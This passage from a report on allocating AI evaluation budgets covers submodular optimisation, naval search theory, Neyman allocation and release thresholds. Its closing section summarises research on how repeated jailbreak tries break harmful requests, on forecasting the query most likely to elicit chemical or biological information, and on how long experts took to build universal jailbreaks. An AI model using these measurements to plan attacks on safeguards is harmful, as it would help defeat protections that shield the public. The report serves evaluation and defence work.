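where the maximum is over all feasible allocations v. With a single budget limit, the best v puts everything into the category with the highest marginal return. The team can therefore work out a limit on how much it could still gain without solving the whole problem.

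The problem remains concave if the planner is unsure of the success probabilities. Staib and Jegelka show that if the planner has a distribution over these probabilities, the expected value is an average of concave functions and the problem can still be solved exactly. They also consider a planner who wants the best result under the worst probabilities within some range. That problem is also concave in the spending, but finding the worst probabilities takes a more specialised algorithm.

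Continuous greedy doesn't always reach the exact optimum, because it never takes back budget it has already allocated. In another invented example, a team has four days to divide among general, cyber and privacy testing. Each day of general testing has a 50% chance of exposing an obvious cyber failure and a 50% chance of exposing an obvious privacy failure. Each day of cyber testing has a 50% chance of exposing the obvious cyber failure and a 29.3% chance of exposing a subtle one that general testing would miss. Privacy testing has the same chances of exposing the obvious privacy failure and a subtle one that general testing would miss.

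| | General | Cyber | Privacy | Expected findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous greedy, very thin slices | 1 day | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | 2.46 |
| Best allocation | 0 days | 2 days | 2 days | 2.50 |

General testing has the highest marginal return at the start, so continuous greedy spends the first day on it. Given enough time, testing in the specialised categories also finds the obvious failures, which makes the day of general testing a poor use of the budget. The loss here is under 2%, but a convex solver would avoid it.

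### Why whole units are still hard

When a team can only buy whole units, such as complete runs of a suite or full weeks of an expert's time, the problem is NP-hard even though the formula hasn't changed. Soma, Kakimura and colleagues (2014) note in *Optimal Budget Allocation* that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimal value for the general whole-unit problem, even if every unit costs the same and returns diminish.

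The difficulty already appears when a single unit is certain to expose every failure its category can reveal. A second unit in the same category then adds nothing, so a team with money for K units must find the K categories that together reveal the most failures. This is the maximum coverage problem from the three-suite example, for which Feige proved the 63% limit. An efficient method for finding the best whole-unit allocation would therefore also solve every maximum coverage problem.

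Solving the fractional problem first may not help, because its optimum can be far higher than the value of any plan the team can buy. Suppose the budget is one unit, three categories each hide a different failure, and a whole unit spent on one category has a 99.9% chance of exposing its failure. Under the formula, a third of a unit has a 90% chance, since 0.001^(1/3) is 0.1. Splitting the budget equally therefore gives the fractional optimum of 2.7 expected findings, while the best whole-unit plan gives 0.999.

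Lower success probabilities make the whole-unit problem easier to approximate. If every try leaves some chance that the failure stays hidden, later tries always have some value, so the curvature is below 1. *Maximizing a Monotone Submodular Function with a Bounded Curvature* (2016) uses this to obtain a guarantee better than 1 − 1/e for whole-unit budget allocation.

Whole units are also easy to allocate if they cost the same and the categories don't overlap. The team can rank every possible unit by its marginal return and buy from the top until the money runs out. Since returns diminish, a category's first unit ranks at least as high as its second. *A General Algorithm for the Optimal Distribution of Effort* describes this as a well-known technique for return curves made of straight segments with falling slopes, and extends it to curves whose slopes can also rise.

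### The rule of equal marginal returns

When categories don't overlap, each failure can turn up in only one of them, so the total value is a sum of separate return curves, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). If the last hour in one funded category adds more than the last hour in another, moving a little time from the second to the first would raise the total. At the optimum, every funded category therefore has the same marginal return, μ. A category that receives nothing has a marginal return of at most μ even for its first hour.

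If each curve has diminishing returns, any allocation that meets these conditions and spends the whole budget is optimal. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, gives a short proof of the corresponding result for searches. In terms of testing, imagine charging each category a price of μ per hour. The amount x*ᵢ then maximises fᵢ(xᵢ) − μxᵢ for each category separately, because the category keeps gaining until its marginal return falls to the price. Adding up the categories gives, for any other allocation x within the budget,

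Σ fᵢ(x*ᵢ) − μB ≥ Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) − μ Σ xᵢ ≥ Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) − μB,

so no other allocation can have a higher total value. The proof also suggests how to find the answer. The team guesses a price and works out how many hours each category would take at that price. It then raises the price if the total is over budget and lowers it if money is left over.

Suppose a team has 100 hours for three categories with return curves of the form w(1 − e^(−x/τ)). Here w is the number of failures hidden in the category and τ is a time scale: after τ hours, the team expects to have found 63% of them. The marginal return is (w/τ)e^(−x/τ). Setting this equal to μ gives

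x = τ · ln(w/(τμ)),

or zero if w/τ, the marginal return of the first moment of work, is already below μ. The numbers are invented.

| Category | w | τ (hours) | Best allocation (hours) | Expected findings | Expected findings with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 39.8 | 34.53 | 32.44 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 40.3 | 19.05 | 16.96 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 19.9 | 17.26 | 19.29 |
| Total | | | 100 | 70.84 | 68.69 |

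At the best allocation, one more hour would add about 0.27 findings in any of the three categories. B gets the most time even though A has more hidden failures, because B's failures take longer to find and its returns fall more slowly.

A and C both start with a marginal return of 2 findings per hour, compared with 0.75 for B, so the best allocation gives the first 29.4 hours to A and C in a ratio of 2:1. By then their marginal returns have fallen to 0.75, and each further hour is split among A, B and C in the ratio 2:4:1. No category loses hours as the budget grows, so continuous greedy with thin slices follows the same path and ends at the exact optimum.

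If categories overlap but the testing consists of independent tries, equal marginal returns still identify the best allocation, but the team has to solve for all the amounts together because spending in one category lowers the marginal returns of others. The rule is unreliable for overlapping fixed suites, as the even split between the two 100-item suites showed.

### Searching for submarines

This rule comes from the problem of finding hidden enemy ships. According to Frost and Stone's *Review of Search Theory* (2001), a US Navy research group began studying how best to use search effort in 1942, in response to German submarines in the Atlantic. The mathematician Bernard Koopman joined the group in 1943 and found the first optimal allocations. His 1946 report on this work was initially classified. In *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, Koopman (1953) presented dividing limited effort between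 two related tasks as a general problem, and Koopman (1957) applied the same approach to searching an area.

The basic model uses the same formula as independent tries, and Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives it step by step. A searcher travels a distance L at random through a region of area A, and can detect the object within a strip of width W. If we divide the path into N short pieces, each has a chance of about WL/(NA) of detecting the object. The chance that all of them miss it is (1 − WL/(NA))^N, which approaches e^(−WL/A) as the pieces get shorter. If the object is in that region with probability p, the chance of finding it there is

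p(1 − e^(−WL/A)).

This is the curve from the three-category example, with p in place of w and A/W in place of τ. A search takes longer in a larger region and less time with a wider strip. The navy was looking for one object that could be in any of several regions, while testers look for many failures, but in both cases the total is the sum of the contributions from each region or category.

Engler shows that Koopman's solution for two regions has the same kind of threshold as category B. If one region is much more promising per unit of area, the searchers put all their effort there until they have covered it thoroughly enough, and only then put any into the other region.

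The random search model underestimates how often a well-organised search succeeds. Frost and Stone compare it with an ideal search in which the searchers detect everything within a fixed range and never cover the same ground twice. The ideal search's chance of success rises in a straight line with effort and reaches 100% when the searchers have covered the whole area. With the same effort, random search succeeds 63% of the time. Testers face the same gap between working through a list of items and making independent tries.

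Later researchers generalized the theory. Charnes and Cooper (1958), in *The Theory of Search*, formulated the allocation as a convex programming problem, which suited it to computers. Frost and Stone explain how the organisers of a search for a lost boy could use this method to work out how many hours to spend in each part of the terrain, even if the parts differ in size and in how easy they are to search. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended Koopman's rule beyond the exponential curve. According to Frost and Stone, the extension covers any detection curve with steadily diminishing returns.

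Koopman also found that planners gain nothing by waiting to see whether the first part of a search succeeds. Engler explains that if it fails and they then allocate additional effort in the best way, the total effort in each region is the same as if they had planned the whole search at the start. While the search continues, planners learn only that nobody has found the object yet, which they already accounted for in the original plan. Red-teamers can learn much more from their first attempts.

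### How much does an equal split lose?

In the three-category example, an equal split achieves 97% of the optimum without any knowledge of the curves. An algorithm that only just met its 63% guarantee would expect 44.8 findings. That is little better than the 43.8 a team could expect if it ignored category A, which has the most hidden failures, and divided its time well between B and C.

The tangent bound is more informative here. At the equal split, the marginal returns are 0.38 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.07 for C. With these values, the bound shows that no allocation can achieve more than 80.6 findings. The team would then know that its equal split reached at least 85% of the optimum before working out the best allocation.

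Search planners found a similar result. When the location of a stationary object follows a bell-shaped distribution, the optimal plan concentrates effort near the centre and gradually reduces it further out. Frost and Stone report that planners can come within 3% of the optimal chance of success by searching a single rectangle evenly, provided they choose the right rectangle. For testers, this suggests that deciding which categories to fund may matter more than fine-tuning the amounts.

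Equal splitting works well in the example because every category has value and 33 hours is long enough for returns to fall considerably in at least two of them. With only 10 hours in total, an equal split would achieve 84% of the optimum, because the best split gives B nothing. In general, if n categories don't overlap and each has diminishing returns, an equal split achieves at least 1/n of the optimum, because 1/n of the budget produces at least 1/n of what the whole budget would produce in the same category. It can do nearly that badly when one category contains all the value and its returns hardly diminish.

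The airline customer-service tests that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed come closer to this unfavourable case. In their data, 24 of the 70 scenarios never produced a failure, so about a third of an equal split went to those scenarios. The others differed in how often they failed and in how severe a failure would be, scored from 1 to 5. The equal split found 25% of the severity-weighted failures available with perfect foresight when it had 50 runs, and still only 37% when it had 300. It reached 81% with 700 runs, but that used most of the 824 recorded trials.

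Perfect foresight is a demanding standard because it means knowing how each run will turn out. But the researchers' adaptive method came much closer to it with 50 runs, so most of the shortfall came from the equal split itself. The researchers also gave full credit every time a scenario failed, even if it had failed before, so the expected return from a scenario stayed the same from one run to the next. An equal split loses much more under this scoring than it would if each failure counted only once.

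## Which goals of evaluation have diminishing returns?

Whether returns diminish depends on the goal as well as the tests. The airline tests had constant returns because repeated failures earned full credit, but the same tests would have diminishing returns if only distinct failures counted. Other teams want to predict scores, measure a failure rate or show that a system is safe enough to release, and for some of these goals the first part of the budget produces no benefit.

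### Finding distinct failures

When each unit of spending is an independent try, the expected number of distinct findings is DR-submodular and also concave, whether or not the findings are weighted by severity, as the previous section showed.

Sometimes a team needs to find only one serious failure, for instance to justify delaying a release. The chance of finding at least one also has diminishing returns, and the best allocation depends on how sure the team is about where the system is weak. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being weak in each of two categories, independently, and each day of testing in a weak category has a 20% chance of exposing a serious failure. Spending ten days on one category gives a 45% chance of finding a failure. Spending five days on each gives 56%, because the team doesn't depend on a single guess. If the team knew that both categories were weak, either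 plan would give 89%.

### Predicting the scores of benchmarks nobody ran

Capability testers often run a few benchmarks to learn how a model would do on many. Smola chooses those few from the scores of earlier models. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another, a score on the first helps to predict the second. Testers run a new model on only the selected benchmarks, and a linear formula based on the correlations between benchmarks predicts its other scores. Smola measures the accuracy of the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the missing scores that they explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than using the average score of earlier models.

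One possible objective, facility location, gives each benchmark credit for its best single predictor in the selection A:

F(A) = Σⱼ max rᵢⱼ, with the maximum over all i in A,

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between benchmarks i and j, or zero if the correlation is negative. The name comes from the problem of placing facilities so that every customer has one nearby. A new benchmark raises the credit for j only if it predicts j better than the current best predictor does. That predictor can only improve as the selection grows, so the gain from any new benchmark can only shrink. Facility location is therefore submodular, and greedy selection reaches at least 63% of its optimum.

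Another objective, explained variance, uses all the selected benchmarks together to predict each of the others. It matches R² exactly if the correlations are right, but it isn't submodular, because two benchmarks can be more useful together than separately. Suppose one benchmark tests reading, a second tests an even mixture of reading and arithmetic, and three more test almost only arithmetic. The reading score alone is useless for predicting the three arithmetic scores. But once the team has run the mixed benchmark, it can use the reading score to subtract the reading part of the mixed score, leaving the arithmetic part. If each fully predicted benchmark counts as 1, Smola's formulas for a case like this give the reading benchmark a gain of 1.5 on its own and 1.85 after the mixed one.

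Such increases also occur in real data. When Smola ran greedy selection, 10% to 14% of the remaining benchmarks' gains rose after a pick. Greedy selection therefore has a weaker, data-dependent guarantee for explained variance. It still reached at least 97.7% of the optimum on average when Smola tested it on sets of three benchmarks, compared with 98.8% for facility location.

Smola also tested two objectives from sensor placement. Entropy measures how uncertain the selected scores are as a group, and mutual information measures how much they reveal about the other scores. Both are submodular, but neither reliably selects the benchmarks that best predict the others. Entropy favours benchmarks that the selected ones predict poorly, even if they are unrelated to everything else. Mutual information favours benchmarks that the others predict well, whether or not they predict the others. In one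 collection of scores, selection by mutual information usually started with Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. The other benchmarks together explained 95% of the variation in its score, but its score predicted theirs with an R² of only 0.17. Selection by explained variance usually started with a set of astronomy questions, which predicted the other scores with an R² of 0.53.

Smola compared the objectives on 11 tables of public scores, selecting three, five or ten benchmarks. In 32 comparisons, facility location was never significantly worse than entropy or mutual information, and it was significantly better than each of them in 15. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six, but by at most 0.005. An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information, but Smola withdrew that advice because the comparison depended on how rounding errors broke a tie in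 entropy's first pick.

The objective without the 63% guarantee thus did at least as well as the one with it, while two other submodular objectives did worse. Submodularity helps a team maximise a formula, but the team still has to choose a formula that measures what it wants. Nian and colleagues found something similar when they selected test items for tuning prompts. Prompts tuned on items chosen by facility location, which picks items to represent the whole pool, scored 64.6 on average, compared with 66.0 for randomly chosen items and 67.6 for the items on which a model expressed the least confidence.

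Accounting for the length of each test can matter more than the choice of objective. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 57 subjects with between 100 and 1,534 questions each. With a budget of 1% of all its questions, facility location reached an R² of 0.836 when Smola took the length of each subject into account, but only 0.373 when the ranking ignored length. Random selection reached 0.707. At budgets of 2% to 5%, the simpler rule of taking the shortest subjects first did slightly better than the length-aware method, because MMLU scores are so closely correlated that many short subjects predict nearly as well as a few carefully chosen ones.

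None of this works if the correlations are unreliable, because any guarantee covers only the objective estimated from them. BenchPress, a collection of scores for 83 models on 49 benchmarks, has about two thirds of its entries missing. On this data, no method significantly beat random selection at any number of benchmarks. Based on the estimated correlations, five benchmarks should have given an R² of 0.756, but the actual R² was −0.085, which is worse than predicting the average every time.

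The selection also covers only the benchmarks in the objective. Smola removed whole groups of related benchmarks, chose from the rest, and tried to predict the missing group. On four of six tables, facility location predicted the missing group no better than random selection did. Safety testers therefore can't count on a selection based on existing benchmarks to be informative about a new kind of danger. They can, however, start with mandatory benchmarks and let greedy selection add others, since facility location remains monotone and submodular.

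### Measuring a failure rate

Some teams want to know how often a system fails, not in how many ways. Suppose category i makes up a share Wᵢ of actual use, and the system fails there with probability pᵢ. The overall failure rate is Σ Wᵢpᵢ. If the team runs nᵢ independent trials in each category and weights the observed rates by Wᵢ, the variance of its estimate is

Σ Wᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ, where σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

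One more trial in category i lowers the variance by about Wᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ². At the best allocation, this marginal return is the same in every category, which gives

nᵢ = B · Wᵢσᵢ / Σ Wⱼσⱼ.

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Each category receives trials in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation. If a trial in category i costs cᵢ, the team also divides that category's share by √cᵢ. The standard deviation is highest when the system fails half the time and zero when it always or never fails. The largest allocations therefore usually go to large categories with accuracy near 50%, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes.

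Here is an invented example with 1,000 trials.

| Category | Share of use | Failure rate | Trials under Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 80% | 1% | 532 |
| Specialist requests | 15% | 10% | 301 |
| Hostile requests | 5% | 50% | 167 |

The overall failure rate is 4.8%, and this allocation estimates it with a standard error of 0.47 percentage points. An equal split would need about 1,200 trials to be as precise, and a split in proportion to use would need about 1,500.

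Each category has its own curve with diminishing returns, so the team can find the best allocation exactly and doesn't need the 63% guarantee. That guarantee would be weak here anyway. If the variance starts at 100 and the best plan would reduce it to 1, a plan that achieves 63% of that reduction still leaves it at about 37.

The harder problem is that nobody knows the standard deviations before testing. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, proposes a pilot in which the team queries the model a few times on each question, estimates the standard deviations, and divides the remaining budget by Neyman's rule. But small pilots can mislead. In the example, 20 pilot trials on everyday requests would reveal no failures 82% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the category that needs more than half of the trials would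 get none after the pilot. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that errors from a small pilot can make the final estimate less precise than an equal split would. The method in *TS-Neyman* (2026) keeps updating its estimates during the test instead of relying on the pilot alone.

The estimates can also come from another model. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) run a smaller, cheaper model ten times on every test item and group the items by how much its answers disagree. They then label more items from the groups where its answers are less consistent. With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. On average, it saved 22.9% of the labelling budget at the same precision. To limit the damage if the smaller model is a poor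 guide, they add 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation. The original estimates can't exceed 0.5, so the sampling rate in one group can be at most about 1.7 times the rate in another.

A team that wants to minimize the largest error, rather than the error in an overall average, needs a different rule from Neyman's. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies language models that score other models' answers. Such a judge may give the same answer different scores, so evaluators query it repeatedly and take the average. If the scores for answer i have standard deviation σᵢ, the average of nᵢ scores has an error of about σᵢ/√nᵢ. The largest error is smallest when the errors for all answers are equal, which requires queries in proportion to the variance σᵢ², rather than to the standard deviation as in Neyman's rule. A greedy rule achieves this by always sending the next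 query to the answer with the largest σᵢ²/nᵢ.

Saha and colleagues tested a version that estimates the variances as it runs. They used 1,000 answers, two judge models and four qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness. With 50,000 queries, its largest error was 16% to 36% lower than that of an equal split in all eight combinations of judge and quality. The results only partly support the researchers' claim that it can halve the number of queries. In four combinations, 50,000 adaptive queries did at least as well as 100,000 equally divided ones, but in the other four the error was 6% to 22% higher. The researchers also tuned one of the method's settings on these experiments, and a poor choice removed most of the advantage. Repeated queries can only reduce random variation, so they don't help if a judge is consistently wrong.

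### Protecting the worst-tested category

When a team's goal is to maximise its total findings, success in one category can make up for neglect in another. To avoid this, the team can maximise the minimum of f₁, …, fₙ, where fᵢ is the share of the failures in category i that it expects to find. In the earlier ten-day example, the team would maximise its expected findings by spending seven days on category A and three on B. It would expect to find 79% of the failures in A but only 49% in B. With five days on each, it would expect to find 67% in both. The team would give up about 0.3 expected findings to raise the lower share by 18 percentage points.

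The minimum of the fᵢ need not be submodular, even if every fᵢ is. If neither category has had any testing, a day on A adds nothing to the minimum, because the share for B is still zero. After a day on B, the same day on A raises the minimum from 0 to 20%. Greedy selection also has no basis for choosing a category at the start, since testing any single category leaves the minimum at zero.

If spending is divisible and every try is independent, each fᵢ is concave. The minimum of concave functions is also concave, so a convex solver can still find the best allocation.

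Choosing whole suites is much harder. Suppose a category counts as covered if the team runs at least one suite that tests it. The minimum is then above zero only if the chosen suites cover every category. Deciding whether the budget allows this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best minimum would have to solve that problem.

Anari, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Robust Submodular Maximization*, get around this by allowing the team to overspend. They guess a target γ that the best selection can reach in every category, then maximise

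g(S) = (1/n) Σ min(fᵢ(S), γ).

Because of the cap at γ, a category that has reached the target can't make up for one that hasn't. The capped average is monotone and submodular, so greedy selection works again. The method spends a full budget in each round and closes at least half of the remaining gap. Since each category counts for only 1/n of the average, the average has to come very close to γ before the team can be sure that no category is far behind. With 12 categories and a permitted shortfall of 10%, this can take eight budgets. The overspending may be much smaller in practice. In a test on film recommendations with 20 objectives, the limit was five films per group and the theory allowed up to 60, but the method needed only about 15.

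If the team can use fractions, continuous greedy offers a weaker guarantee for every category without overspending. At each step, Anari and colleagues look for a plan that gains value in every category at a rate at least equal to that category's gap to the target. Such a plan always exists because the top-up from the proof of the 63% guarantee, which raises the current allocation to the level of the best one, closes the gap in all categories at once. Every category reaches at least 63% of the target after one full budget and at least 86% after two, so getting close to the full target takes extra spending even with fractions. Being that close also protects the weakest category if the team must then round the fractions to whole suites, because rounding preserves each category's value only on average.

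### Showing that a system meets a threshold

A release decision may depend on a claim such as "the system fails in less than 1% of cases". If the team wants 95% confidence, a system that doesn't meet the claim should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. When the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 299, so the claim requires 299 trials without a failure. At 150 trials the chance is still 22%, so the team can't make the claim even if none of them fail.

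If the only goal is to support the claim, the value of testing is therefore a step function. It stays at zero for the first 298 trials and jumps to its full value at the 299th. The number of clean trials needed rises as the threshold falls, from 59 for a claim of less than 5% to 2,995 for a claim of less than 0.1%.

An equal split is a poor choice for this goal. Suppose a team has 1,200 trials and wants to make the 1% claim, which requires 299 trials, in as many of 12 categories as possible. If it runs 100 trials in each category, it can't make the claim in any of them, even if the system never fails. If it concentrates its trials, it can test the claim in four categories. Methods that follow marginal returns don't help, because a trial adds no value unless it is the last one a category needs. A better method is to treat each claim as a block of 299 trials and choose the blocks with the highest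 expected value. If the claims need different numbers of trials, this becomes the knapsack problem, and dynamic programming can find an exact solution if the categories don't overlap.

The expected value has to include the chance of success. A system that fails in one of every 1,000 cases meets the claim of a failure rate below 1%, but it has only a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. A plan that permits one failure needs 473 trials, and the same system would pass it 92% of the time. The team has to choose its plan in advance, because extending the test only after seeing a failure would give a system that doesn't meet the claim a second chance to pass.

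The team also has to decide what the claim covers. If the team draws 299 trials from all categories in proportion to actual use and finds no failures, the results support the claim for use as a whole, but not for any single category.

The team can remove the step by changing its goal from testing a fixed claim to reporting the highest failure rate compatible with its results at 95% confidence. This limit is 2.0% after 150 clean trials, 1.0% after 299 and 0.5% after 598. The trials are the same, but each one now lowers the limit, with diminishing returns.

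### When a little information is worth nothing

Small amounts of testing can be worthless even without a formal threshold. In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) explains that if more information is eventually useful, its marginal value must then rise over some range. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives the intuition that someone who clearly prefers one action gains nothing from evidence too weak to change that preference.

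Suppose a system is either sound and never fails, or flawed and fails in 1% of trials. Releasing a sound system is worth 1, releasing a flawed one is worth −9, and holding the system back is worth 0. The team should therefore release it only if the chance of a flaw is 10% or less. For these invented numbers, the table shows how much a planned number of trials adds to the expected value of the decision.

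| Trials | Chance of a flaw is 50% at first, so the team would hold | Chance of a flaw is 5% at first, so the team would release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 300 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

A team that would hold the system back by default needs 219 clean trials before it can decide to release it. With fewer trials, it will hold the system back whatever the results. A team that would release the system by default can change its decision after the first trial, because a single failure proves that the system is flawed. For this team, the returns on testing diminish from the start. Continuous greedy can therefore suit the same tests when a team is looking for reasons to stop a release, but not when it is looking for enough evidence to allow one.

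Chade and Schlee's account of the theorem helps explain the difference. One of its conditions is that a small amount of information can change beliefs only slightly, and a test that occasionally produces proof of a flaw doesn't meet it. In the first column, that proof has no value because the team was going to hold the system back anyway. Chade and Schlee conclude that the theorem's conditions are strong, but that increasing returns are hard to rule out in general. They give an example in which every additional observation is worth more than the one before.

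Whitmeyer argues that the result depends on how one measures information. If people can choose the most useful evidence for any given amount of information, the value of information is concave and even the first small amount is worth something. They could choose a small chance of very strong evidence instead of weak evidence every time. Testers can't always buy evidence in that form. The team in the first column, for example, would need a test that occasionally proved a system sound, and ordinary trials can't do that.

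The same problem arises when a team must choose among several options, such as competing safeguards. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* studies how to divide a measurement budget when the goal is to pick the best alternative. When many alternatives look identical at first, it is often better to ignore some and measure the rest thoroughly than to measure all of them equally, because superficial comparisons may not change the choice.

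### Choosing a method for each goal

| Goal | Do returns diminish? | Best available method |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings, weighted by severity | Yes, if tries are independent | Convex solver for divisible spending, greedy methods for whole units |
| Predicting scores on other benchmarks | Yes for facility location, not always for explained variance | Greedy selection that takes costs into account, if the correlations are reliable |
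| Precise overall failure rate | Yes | Neyman allocation, with cautious estimates of the standard deviations |
| Best result for the worst-tested category | Not in the submodular sense | Convex solver if tries are independent and spending is divisible, capped average with extra budget for whole suites |
| Pass-or-fail claim | No, the value is zero until the test is large enough | Fund complete tests and choose among them as a knapsack problem |

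## Do returns on red-teaming fall off in practice?

The red-teaming return curves so far in this report come from formulas and invented numbers. Published measurements show that returns fall when a program makes many independent attempts, but often far more slowly than the exponential curves in the earlier examples. Companies and government institutes mostly publish how long human experts took to reach one important finding, which isn't enough to establish the shape of their curve.

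### Many tries at the same requests

Repeated sampling is the best-measured case. A program sends a model the same harmful request many times, with or without small changes, and counts the attack as successful if any response complies. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is again 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, compared this formula with attack data that John Hughes and colleagues had published in 2024. The data cover 159 harmful requests, several leading models of the time and up to 10,000 tries per request. For each request on its own, the chance of having no success yet fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. But for most models, the share of all requests that remained unbroken fell more slowly, roughly as a power law, a·K^(−b). (Strictly,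 the power law describes the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost equal to the unbroken share once that share is small.)

Each halving of the unbroken share takes the same number of extra tries if the decline is exponential, but under a power law it requires multiplying the total number of tries by a fixed factor. If b is ½, for example, that factor is four.

An invented example with two groups of requests shows why the average falls so slowly. Fifty requests are easy, with a 20% chance of success per try, and 50 are hard, with a 0.1% chance. The last column shows what would happen if all 100 had the average chance of about 10%.

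| Tries per request | Easy requests broken | Hard requests broken | Total | Total if all were average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 0.5 | 45 | 65 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.8 | 55 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 31.6 | 82 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The easy requests break early, and after about 24 tries per request, most new successes come from the hard ones. After that, returns are low but fall very slowly. After 50 rounds, one more try at each of the 100 requests breaks 0.048 more requests on average, and after 500 rounds it still breaks 0.030.

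With many groups of ever harder requests, the curve becomes a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the exponent is b exactly when the density of requests with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. A smaller b therefore means more requests that are almost impossible to break. Llama 3 8B had no such requests. The attacks broke every request within the available tries, and the share of unbroken requests fell faster than any power law.

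Returns still diminish despite the long tail, so the exact methods for independent tries apply here too. But a team can easily misjudge the curve from early results. An exponential curve fitted to the first ten rounds of the example would level off at about 50 broken requests. By round 50, it would predict less than 1/300 of the actual return, and a team that relied on it would move its money elsewhere too soon.

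Schaeffer and colleagues extrapolate more accurately by estimating how p varies across requests, taking into account how many requests have had no success yet. They then calculate the whole curve from that distribution. On artificial data with a known exponent, their error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. Equivalently, their method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing for the same accuracy.

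These curves count broken requests, not distinct findings. If one weakness explains many of the successes, the number of findings levels off much earlier.

### Forecasting from a small pilot

Testers can also keep writing new queries and look for the most dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a pilot of 100 to 1,000 queries to try to predict how bad the worst of many thousands will be. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if the pilot produces no failures.

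The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the pilot. It then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest score among 10,000 or 90,000 queries. This assumes that −ln p for the best query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

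Suppose the best of 100 queries has an elicitation probability p of 0.01% and the best of 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of ¾. Applying the same factor to each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 2.25 for 10,000 queries (p = 0.6%) and 1.69 for 100,000 (p = 2%). The risk keeps growing, but each query adds less to it on average. A new query raises the risk only if its elicitation probability is higher than that of every earlier query, which happens less often as queries accumulate.

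In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues forecast the probability that the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit that information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

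They also applied the forecasts to a small budgeting problem. A red team can generate queries with a cheap model or with a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much per query, and it wants to find the single most effective query it can within its budget. After a pilot with both models, the team forecasts the result of spending the whole budget on each. Over 223 settings, the forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time. Always choosing the model that was the better choice more often would have been right 54% of the time.

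Many of the mistakes did little harm because the two options were almost equally good. When the resulting probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In the other 21% of these cases, the team would have chosen an option less than a hundredth as good. If marginal returns were as hard to estimate, the quality factor α in the continuous greedy guarantee could be as low as 0.01 in a bad case, and the guarantee would shrink to about 1% of the optimum. So a pilot like this can improve decisions on average and still not support a useful worst-case guarantee.

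The queries in these experiments all came from a fixed source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their queries in response to the model.

### New tests instead of repeated ones

Returns fall more slowly if a test generator avoids repeating itself. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, had a model write safety tests for 16 AI agents, covering four risk categories for each agent. They counted the distinct sequences of tool calls the tests aimed to trigger, such as reading an email and then sending a reply.

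When the model saw its earlier tests and had to write something different, 30 tests per agent and category covered 28.4 distinct sequences on average. A random sample of about seven tests covered 6.6, so returns had barely begun to fall off. When the model wrote each test without seeing the others, 30 tests covered only 15.6 to 18.3 sequences, depending on the method.

This measures variety in the tests, and a new sequence of tool calls may not expose a new failure. Zhou and colleagues measured failures separately, over three rounds of rewriting. On agents running GPT-5-mini, three independent rewrites caused failures on 34% of the tests that the agent had initially refused, compared with 46% for three rewrites that used the agent's earlier behaviour. Using the earlier behaviour helped, but three rounds are too few to show whether returns were rising or falling.

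### Hours to the first finding

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, gives the time the institute's human experts needed to develop a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of prohibited requests.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
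| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Model with downloadable weights and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

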